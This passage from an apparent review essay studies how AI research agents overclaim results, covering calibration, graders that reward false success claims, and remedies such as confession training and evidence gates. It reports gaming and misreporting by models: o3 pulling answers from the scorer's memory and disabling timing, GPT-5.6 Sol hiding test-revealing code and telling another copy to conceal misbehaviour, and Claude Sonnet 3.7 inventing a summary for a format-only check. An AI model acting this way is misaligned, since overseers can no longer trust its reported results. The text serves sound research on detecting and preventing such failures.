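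Telling the models to look for bugs lowered the confidence of all of them, but only some seem to have detected actual flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence in working patches by 11 points and in failed ones by 12. Rescaling its original estimates would have corrected them better. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. These wider gaps suggest real detection, but they aren't statistically significant.

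One patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%. The patch did fail. The model could find the flaw when it looked for one, so the ordinary review missed it because it didn't look. Someone who only counted missed flaws would mistake this for a lack of ability.

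#### Newer models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that newer models are clearly better calibrated, meaning that they estimate their overall success rate more accurately, with the largest improvement in Anthropic's Claude models. But discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they will fail, has stagnated or got worse on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and tools.

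*Blind Spots* (2026) still finds overconfidence in every model it covers. The models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

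GLM-5.2 was also tested in AutoResearchEval. In 84 of 100 runs, it found a severe flaw and left it uncorrected, about as often as the other models did. The tasks were very different, so this proves little about calibration itself, but it suggests that better self-knowledge on short tasks won't be enough to make an agent withdraw a bad claim.

A program can check the answers to all these tasks. The software repairs took at most about 15 minutes each, while a research project takes hours or days. An agent's belief that its paper is good is much harder to score, because someone first has to judge the paper. The software figures are evidence that agents misjudge their chances of success, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often agents do so in research.

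### Does a fresh copy judge better than the author?

Judging their own work can't be the whole reason agents are overconfident about it. The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues used were fresh copies of the model with no memory of writing the patch, and they were still badly overconfident.

Kaddour and colleagues also had two of the models review each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches the higher scores. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT also had the higher success rate on the full set of 100 tasks, so the scores may reflect better patches rather than favouritism.

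The models were also no better at telling working patches from failed ones when the other model had written them. GPT ranked a working patch above a failed one 55% of the time on its own work and 39% of the time on Gemini's. Gemini did so 57% of the time on its own work and 55% of the time on GPT's. If the problem were poor self-assessment, each model should have judged the other's patches better than its own. The figures are very rough because there were only 25 tasks, but they give some support to the missing judgment explanation, since the models were about as bad at judging each other's work as their own.

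In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software tasks and, after every tool call, asked the model in the same session to estimate its own chance of success. All ten were overconfident, and the models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they were failing.

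Fresh copies that read an unfinished run grow less confident as they see more of it. Kaddour and colleagues showed copies of Claude Opus 4.5 the first quarter, half and three quarters of each run, and their average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below the true success rate of 27%. Agents doing the work grew more confident as they went, which suggests that taking part inflates an agent's estimate. However, the two experiments used different Claude models, tasks and prompts, and the prompt for the fresh copies told them to consider signs of confusion.

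The onlookers' doubt also did little to distinguish good runs from bad ones, since their estimates fell by similar amounts on runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed. A fresh copy may therefore correct an agent's optimism without identifying which results are wrong. In the older experiment, agents judging their own work had some advantage here, because several Sonnet models were better at telling successes from failures once they had submitted an answer and looked back at it.

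A direct test would have the agent that did the work and a fresh copy review the same finished work under the same prompt, but neither experiment did this. The run logs probably contain useful evidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple statistical model on signals from entire agent runs, such as how the agent's confidence changed along the way. The model predicted success better than strong existing methods on eight benchmarks.

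### Knowing and deciding

Overconfidence matters more if it affects agents' decisions. Barkan and colleagues tested whether it does by offering models nine programming jobs in a row. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers picked the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore roughly break even.

The models saw the outcome of each job they took, yet all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence had dropped only a little, but its choices were risk-averse enough that this led it to turn jobs down. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates.

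In this game, the mistake was in the estimate, and the decision followed from it. The agents with the broken search tool, by contrast, judged the results useless and carried on anyway. The load-forecasting agent also called its own finding uninterpretable but kept it in the abstract.

In the job game, agents had to accept or decline immediately after each estimate. The search agents didn't have to make such a choice until a scaffold removed every option except answering, and then they stopped. In AutoResearchEval, the agent could write its review and finish without changing anything. An agent's opinion of its own work seems to affect what it does mainly when the set-up forces a decision right after the agent forms that opinion. This would explain why the same model can look candid in its review and careless in its abstract.

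## Does training reward agents for claiming success?

Training can reward false claims of success, and the best available comparison suggests that training makes related kinds of cheating more common. But that comparison covers coding and short office tasks, not research papers, so it is unclear how much of the overclaiming in agents' papers comes from training. At least two other explanations fit much of the same behaviour.

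### How a grader can reward a false claim

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person, or another model with a list of criteria.

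Suppose a developer trains an agent on projects like the invented classifier study, and the trick in one of them doesn't work. The agent attempts that project ten times. In nine papers it reports that the trick failed, and in the tenth it claims an improvement. The grader reads only the papers and gives 1 for a convincing improvement and 0 for anything else. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, which here is 0.1. The false claim scores 0.9 above average and each honest report scores 0.1 below, so training makes the false claim more likely and honest reports less likely.

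The result is the same whether the agent invented the improvement or misread a bug. If all ten papers had been honest, they would all have scored 0, and this method would not have favoured any of them. So training can reinforce false claims only if the agent makes them at least occasionally.

A better grader would catch some false claims and give some credit for honest failure. Let an accepted claim of success earn 1, a detected false claim cost *c*, and an honest report of failure earn *h*. Let *d* be the probability that the grader detects a false claim. A false claim then earns on average:

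(1 − *d*) − *dc* = 1 − *d*(1 + *c*)

This is more than *h* whenever *d* is below (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*).

| Reward for honest failure (*h*) | Cost of a detected false claim (*c*) | A false claim pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 7% |

In the first row, a false claim pays unless detection is certain, because an agent that has failed has nothing to lose.

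The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of realistic values for *d*. It caught selection by test score 32% of the time from the paper alone and 67% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With *h* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, hiding the selection would earn an average of 0.36 from a grader that saw only the paper, slightly more than honesty would, and −0.34 from a grader that saw everything. But the auditor also wrongly flagged 27% of sound projects. If wrong flags were penalized as heavily as correct ones, a real success would earn 0.46 on average instead of 1, not much more than an honest failure.

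Changing the other two numbers has drawbacks as well. At *h* = 0.8, training would barely encourage an agent to try a problem it has a 10% chance of solving, because the agent earns 0.82 on average if it tries and reports the outcome honestly, and 0.80 if it reports failure without trying.

A higher penalty affects only the claims that the grader detects. With *c* = 1, a blatant false claim that the grader catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, while a subtle one that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.8. Training against this grader would remove the blatant claims and make the subtle ones more common.

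### Grading that favours a guess

An agent is often uncertain whether its claim is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse this case for factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They use a grader that has the right answer and gives 1 point for it, and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a model never scores better by answering "I don't know", however uncertain it is. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average.

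If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive only when *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). Kalai and colleagues turn the formula around and propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, then charging *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

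They also looked at how ten popular benchmarks score answers. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes the tests or doesn't. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even its criteria suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

The same argument implies that a research agent that is 40% sure of its finding should announce it if it would otherwise get no reward. The incentive is stronger than in a quiz because the grader of a research paper usually has no answer key and will accept some wrong findings too.

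This is an argument about scores, though, not an experiment on training. Benchmarks influence a model only if developers train or select models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues also show that models can make false statements without being rewarded for them. In their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. They cite evidence that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, has reduced some common falsehoods.

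### A disputed experiment with human graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on human graders directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings.

In one task, a small language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, training rewarded a small model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

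Thirty-five people then judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, but the share of correct output hardly changed. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained story model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

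Problems with the set-up make these numbers hard to trust. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories off early. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good rather than for reaching the correct answer.

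Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn the right answers, but the original pattern also depended on something else in the set-up. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

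The 2024 figures are thus poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the flawed set-up has something in common with automated research. An agent often cannot solve its research problem, and a grader who sees only the paper lacks the files that would expose a wrong answer. If a developer trained agents under those conditions, writing persuasive papers might be the easiest thing for them to learn.

### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

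*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models with their earlier versions. Each later version had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, on tasks that included maths and code. Specification gaming here means reward hacking in ordinary use, not during training.

The researchers built eight settings in which the model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent that was short of its quota could reach it by recording invalid sales. In another, one of the tests for a programming problem required a wrong output, so a program had to produce that output to pass every test.

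The data-entry setting most closely resembles fabricating a result. The model had to complete several small tasks and save the answers in a file, but the description of one task was blank. According to the prompt, a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, saw that it tested only the format, and invented a summary.

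All four models gamed their tasks more often after reinforcement learning, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The model with the 170% rise gamed its tasks 2.7 times as often as before, so about 63% of its gaming was additional. For the model with the 32% rise, about 24% was additional. That model's earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison probably understates the effect. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with training that included a lot of code.

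Reinforcement learning also made the models more capable, which complicates the comparison. Some earlier versions got stuck in settings such as data entry before they could game anything. The trained models also mentioned the weaknesses of the checks more often, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models thought about those weaknesses more or only wrote more of their thoughts down. They also couldn't tell whether training had directly rewarded similar tricks or had encouraged a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Reinforcement learning can't be the only source of the gaming, since the earlier versions did some too.

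### Reward hacking in frontier models

Tests of commercial models can show whether a model knows what it is doing, though not what training changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks. One task, described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), asked for a fast program to compute running totals. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

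METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale therefore doesn't prove that the model knew it was cheating.

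The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR thinks this access made the scorer easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea of bypassing it, though these research tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

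On one task, METR added instructions that told o3 to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and ran it 20 times with each version. The instructions made almost no difference to how often o3 cheated. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

METR also paid people to do these tasks, offering more for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. A reward for high scores evidently doesn't make everyone cheat. However, the people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

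Even with the full log, it can be hard to tell whether a model broke a rule because of incentives or inability. In one METR task that allowed only certain programming operations, models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores. METR left this task out of its examples because the models might have learned to break such rules for reward, or might have forgotten them.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem persisted a year later. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

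The cheating kept METR from reliably measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer incidents, because training might then have taught the model to avoid detection. METR wrote under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the text, and says the review changed none of its conclusions.

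OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), states that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. This comparison provides little evidence about overclaiming, because going beyond a request is different from claiming that failed work succeeded. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), published when OpenAI first gave selected partners access to the model, notes that the system card acknowledged cases of cheating and fabrication.

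A model that cheats on scored tasks may still report research honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative finding in its single run on the TabPFN question, where it had no scoring program to exploit.

### Rewarding honesty separately

If one score covers both success and honesty, a false claim can gain more points for success than it loses for dishonesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to score the two separately. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer.

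OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average rate of missed confessions was 4.4%. OpenAI describes this as the probability that the model both breaks an instruction and doesn't confess, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in half of the tests, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

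OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader, and the model learned to fool it. Its answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that the truth is usually easier to support with evidence than an invented story.

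This is the most direct sign that models can have information about their failures that they leave out of their main answers. Some agents in AutoResearchEval similarly named a fatal flaw in their reviews but left the claim in the abstract. However, OpenAI trained its model to confess, whereas those agents were only told to review their work.

Under confession training, a false claim earns the same reward as before, and the model earns an additional reward for admitting it in a separate confession. OpenAI accordingly describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. Almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A research agent that mistakes a data leak for a discovery wouldn't know it had anything to confess. OpenAI ran these experiments on a small scale and calls them a proof of concept.

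### A literature with few null results

An agent could also overclaim without being rewarded for it, because it learned to write papers from a literature in which nearly every study succeeds. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles in more than 150 political science journals. Among the articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts.

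Pretraining trains a model to predict what usually comes next in a text. If it has seen dozens of abstracts that claim an effect for each one that reports none, it will tend to claim an effect too. Having its own results in context should make its abstract more accurate, but published papers give it few examples of clear null results reported plainly.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan argues that automated research could make this bias worse. He estimates a "null result gap", a measure of how far the literature over-represents positive findings, at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. He estimates that the distortion could grow by a factor of 2.18 when an agent retrieves biased papers, writes a new paper based on them and has an automated judge evaluate it. If the three stages contributed equally, each would add about 30%. Chauhan calls these first-order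 estimates, so the factor follows from his assumptions rather than from measurements of a working system.

The explanation could be tested. If it is right, the same agent should overclaim more in drug discovery than in cancer biology when it does comparable work in both, and models should overclaim before any reinforcement learning. The earlier versions in the before-and-after comparison did game their tasks, which is consistent with the second prediction, but a model wouldn't learn from journals to invent a missing summary.

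Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the idea that training rewards claims of success. The NeuriCo agents reported null results honestly in their analyses, and the first TabPFN agent wrote an entirely negative paper. Even that agent overclaimed when it concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work. An impossibility result is easier to present as a contribution than a handful of failed attempts. Training with a grader that rewards contributions would encourage such a claim, but so would imitating published papers.

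### Instructions that leave no way to stop

A research agent's instructions usually require a finished paper. If they provide no way to report failure, an honest agent whose approach fails has to break an instruction, and it may write up whatever it has. The instructions in the TabPFN study had this gap.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the data-entry setting to skip any task they couldn't solve. With this instruction, the rate of invented answers was below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, where it was 7%. The models could evidently notice the missing description and leave the answer out, so inability is a poor explanation for the answers they invent under the ordinary prompt.

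The way out worked less well in programming, where models could enter a command to give up on a problem. Across all settings with an impossible task, having a way out greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, but made no difference or slightly increased it for the others. An explicit instruction not to use a particular trick reduced gaming for every model but one, which rarely gamed its tasks anyway. o3 responded differently to METR's general instructions not to cheat. The more specific wording may have helped, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers can't name every trick in advance.

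These results don't rule out an effect of training. A model may have learned to produce an answer no matter what because a missing answer always scored zero in training. It can infer from the new sentence that this task is different. If so, the model acquired the habit in training, even though the prompt determines when it appears.

### Separating incentives from inability

The most convincing way to test the reward explanation would be to train two copies of one model on the same research tasks with different graders. One grader would read only the papers, and the other would also check them against the code and logs. Both copies would then write abstracts for new projects from the same finished project files. If the copy graded only on its papers overclaimed more, the difference in grading would be the cause, since the copies would otherwise have had the same training and evidence.

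Existing studies have done parts of this test. The before-and-after comparison varies whether a model had reinforcement learning, but not what the grader could see. OpenAI's confession experiment varies the reward, and the model gives a more honest account when it is rewarded only for honesty. However, that experiment concerns instructions, not scientific findings. Chandna and colleagues changed what the grader could see, but they also gave the model more to read at the same time.

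Researchers could also test this without any training, by giving an agent a finished project with a known null result and asking it to write an abstract. They would tell the agent in half of the trials that the reviewer will read only the abstract, and in the other half that the reviewer will rerun the code. The agent must not be able to change the project files. Otherwise, an agent that expects an inspection might do better experiments, and its claims would become more accurate even if it were no more honest about its results.

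If the agent claimed less when it expected the rerun, it must have been able to see that the stronger claim was unsupported. If it made the same false claim in both conditions, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent might not recognise the problem, or it might have learned a habit in training that it follows whoever is checking. Asking it to confess afterwards would help to distinguish these explanations.

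METR found that o3 cheated far more often when it could read the scoring program, and in another run Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary after reading that only the format counted. Both cases hint that agents respond to what they know about the check, but neither was a controlled test in which only the agent's expectations changed. The data-entry setting would be a convenient place to run such a test, with one checking program that tests only the format and another that compares each answer with its source.

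## Do stronger models and outside checks reduce these failures?

Newer models more often write papers that match their own files, but they don't clearly do better research. Lee and colleagues gave the same 15 follow-up projects to successive models from two companies. Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. The table shows in how many of each model's 15 papers the judge found each fault.

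| Fault | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent used held-out test data during development | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis or explanation is inadequate | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Paper misses the scientist's targets | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

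An agent can compare two files to correct a number that contradicts its evidence. To reach a scientific target, it has to find a method that works, and neither company's newer model did this more often than its older one. With only 15 papers per model, the apparent decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance.

Integrity hasn't improved steadily either. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65.3% of the individual integrity criteria, Claude Opus 5 met 59.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 97.8%, but it was also the judge, so it graded itself. Self-grading doesn't affect the increase from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

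An agent can report its results honestly and still give up on the problem. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on all the data. The agent later acknowledged that the method also missed its data-efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these results instead of going back to the method. Lee and colleagues found this "insufficient backtracking" in 34 of the 64 run logs they inspected. They don't break the count down by model, so it is unclear whether newer models do this less.

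### More time, reasoning and agents

Lee and colleagues set no time limit and found no sign that longer runs produced better papers. They measured the relationship with Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when longer runs tend to score higher. Across papers by the same agent, it averaged −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the scientists' own criteria, both indistinguishable from zero. Across different agents on the same paper, it was about −0.3 on both measures, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

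Neither comparison shows what would happen if one agent had more time on one project. Hard projects may take longer and also score worse, which would hide any benefit from extra time. Garikaparthi and colleagues extended their best runs and saw no gain, but they used an older model. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the six-day runs finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have helped them.

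There is less evidence on reasoning effort. All nine of Lee and colleagues' agents ran at their maximum reasoning setting, and 114 of the 135 papers still failed the integrity check. Without runs at lower settings, we can't tell how much the extra reasoning helped.

More agents can help when a task has a fixed score. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested teams of agents that organise themselves. Scripps AI Enablement's summary of the paper reports that one team accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments and lowered a score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, where lower is better. A single-agent system accepted none in 100. In another task, a team raised the correlation between predicted and measured protein fitness by 0.093 on one dataset. The same method, unchanged, gained an average of 0.043 across all 217 datasets in the benchmark, so the improvement was not just luck on the dataset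 where the team had searched.

Most research questions have no such score, so agents must rely on each other's criticism, which only helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a flaw. Three independent reviewers would catch it 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time, but three copies that always miss the same flaws would still catch it only 60% of the time. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes a protein-design team that made one agent the reviewer. This helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Torres also covers MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, which tries to reduce this problem by drawing reviewers from different model families.

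### Gates that block unsupported claims

An evidence gate is a program that blocks a claim unless its supporting files exist. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) built two such gates around MLflow, a tool that records machine-learning experiments.

Before any code runs, the agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the range in which each metric should fall. Three reviewing agents must approve the contract, and the first gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate checks the claim against MLflow. The claim passes only if the run exists and has finished, the promised files are there, and any required metrics are in range. If a claim fails, the agent gets at most two retries per stage.

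Chen tried this on eight tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With prompts for self-criticism but no gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of the claims. With only the gate after the run, two of the eight failed verification. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth, which had a malformed contract. The gates added about 8.3% to the cost of execution.

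These results probably overstate the gates' effect. The agent without gates didn't have to record its work in MLflow, so real but unrecorded work would have counted as a false claim. The single gate also caught both failures that occurred under it. The approval gate's main benefit is stopping a bad contract before the agent uses computing time on it. With no false claims in eight tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 31%.

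This kind of gate doesn't check whether the experiment was any good. MLflow stores whatever numbers the code sends it. In the invented classifier project, the inflated score of 93 would pass because it came from a finished run with all its files. A score computed on placeholder data would pass too. Chen gives the example of a report with a figure of 94.3% when the metrics file shows 76.2%. If the contract allowed any accuracy from 0 to 100, the gate would miss the false figure, because it compares the logged metric with the contract, not with the report.

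The list of required files also has to come from the original plan. In one of Lee and colleagues' projects, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then built a completion checker from the script's list. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on that report in later reviews.

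A well-designed gate can narrow a claim as well as block it. *ResearchLoop* (2026) specifies which files each type of claim needs and how to inspect them. When its designers submitted the claim that "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims", the gate accepted it only for the automated audit that their files covered, not for research in general.

### Diagnosing a failed experiment

A gate can reject a bad result, but the agent still has to decide what to change. Many agents write one free-form reflection and act on it. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that this leads agents either to keep tuning a flawed design or to start over and lose what they had learned. Their system, SAGE, separates the diagnosis from the decision:

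1. If the experiment produced no measurement, SAGE sends the code for repair.
2. Otherwise, a model proposes three to five explanations for the failure and cites evidence from the run for each.
3. A separate critic scores how serious each problem is and decides whether it lies in the method or in the design of the experiment.
4. A fixed rule turns the highest-scoring explanation into an action, such as refining the method, redesigning the test or abandoning the hypothesis.

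SAGE also has safeguards against quitting early and repeating failed ideas. It cannot abandon a hypothesis if a judge is confident that the experiment was valid and the effect was merely small or negative. When it abandons one, it compares each new idea with a record of the failed one and rejects near-copies. This check could have stopped the GPT-5 agents in Garikaparthi and colleagues' study from proposing the same method under new names.

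Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version that used free-form reflection, giving both the same model and budget limits. Across 12 topics, from clustering to high-energy physics, SAGE produced at least one relevant measurement on 11 (92%) and the free-form version on five (42%). On two topics, the free-form version failed because of faults that Ma and colleagues don't attribute to its reflection. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the free-form version on five.

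Most of the failed runs had code that wouldn't run or didn't measure anything, so much of the gain may come from repairing broken code rather than from better scientific judgment. Ma and colleagues credit the routing system as a whole and don't separate the two effects.

The rule that protects weak results also sends the agent back to the same hypothesis. That is right if the hypothesis deserves a better test, but it could also lead to the kind of endless adjustment seen in persistent agents. On the biology topic, SAGE redesigned its experiment three times without fixing the underlying defect.

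SAGE can also decline to write a paper. On one statistics topic, it used up its repair budget without obtaining a measurement and stopped, while the simpler version wrote a paper with unsupported claims.

#### Checking the numbers in a paper

When SAGE does write a paper, it first lists the measured values that the tables may contain. Once the draft is finished, a program checks every number in the tables against the measurements and replaces unmatched numbers with dashes. This removes invented table entries but often leaves a poor paper. Eight papers written this way averaged 2.25 out of 10 in a blind review, and all eight had blank or degraded results tables.

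The program doesn't check the text around the tables. One SAGE paper described its data as Friedman-1, a synthetic dataset, although the code had used California housing data. The AI Scientist v2 made similar errors. One of its papers reported using two particle-physics simulators, but the code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

Even within tables, the check allows a 1% difference for rounding. For accuracies near 81%, that is about 0.8 points, more than the normal variation between runs in the classifier project. An agent that measured 81.2 could report 81.6 and pass. A real number from the wrong experiment could also pass if the program only looks for a matching value.

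### Plans written before the results

A preregistered plan states the hypothesis, the measure and the number of runs before the agent has seen any results. Readers can compare the plan with the paper, which makes selective reporting easier to catch, but they need proof that the plan came first. Lee and colleagues asked for records such as a timestamped plan file and a list of everything the agent had tried, and 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

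*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) shows that preregistered work can need many rounds of checking. Claude designed, ran and wrote up a series of studies under a human author's direction. It recorded each change of plan as a numbered amendment, noting what it knew at the time. The studies then had to pass an independent review, which took between 3 and 11 rounds for eight of them and 21 for the main one. In every case, the second-to-last round still found substantive problems.

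Approval in the final round is limited evidence that a study is sound. If three flaws remain and the reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting each one, the reviewer will miss all three 34% of the time (0.7³). In this series, Claude later found a flaw that the automatic gates and the reviewer had both missed. While reading a rating sheet, it noticed that a program returned exactly the output that the hidden tests had supposedly rejected. The paper says that "we do not know what else of that kind remains".

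A plan can also commit an agent to the wrong test. In the repeat of the TabPFN experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and then tested them on too small a scale.

Another option is to run every reasonable analysis instead of choosing one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), one agent lists the choices an analyst could make with a dataset, and another decides which are defensible. A separate reviewer sends the code back if it finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy. The reader can then see how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, which leaves less room for picking a favourable result. However, this approach misses any analysis the agents don't think of.

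### Reviewers that run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, reports the broadest trial of agents checking each other's research. Maier (2026) describes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and posted them to a shared server with their code and data. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most experiments used fairly small open language models, so other agents could rerun them.

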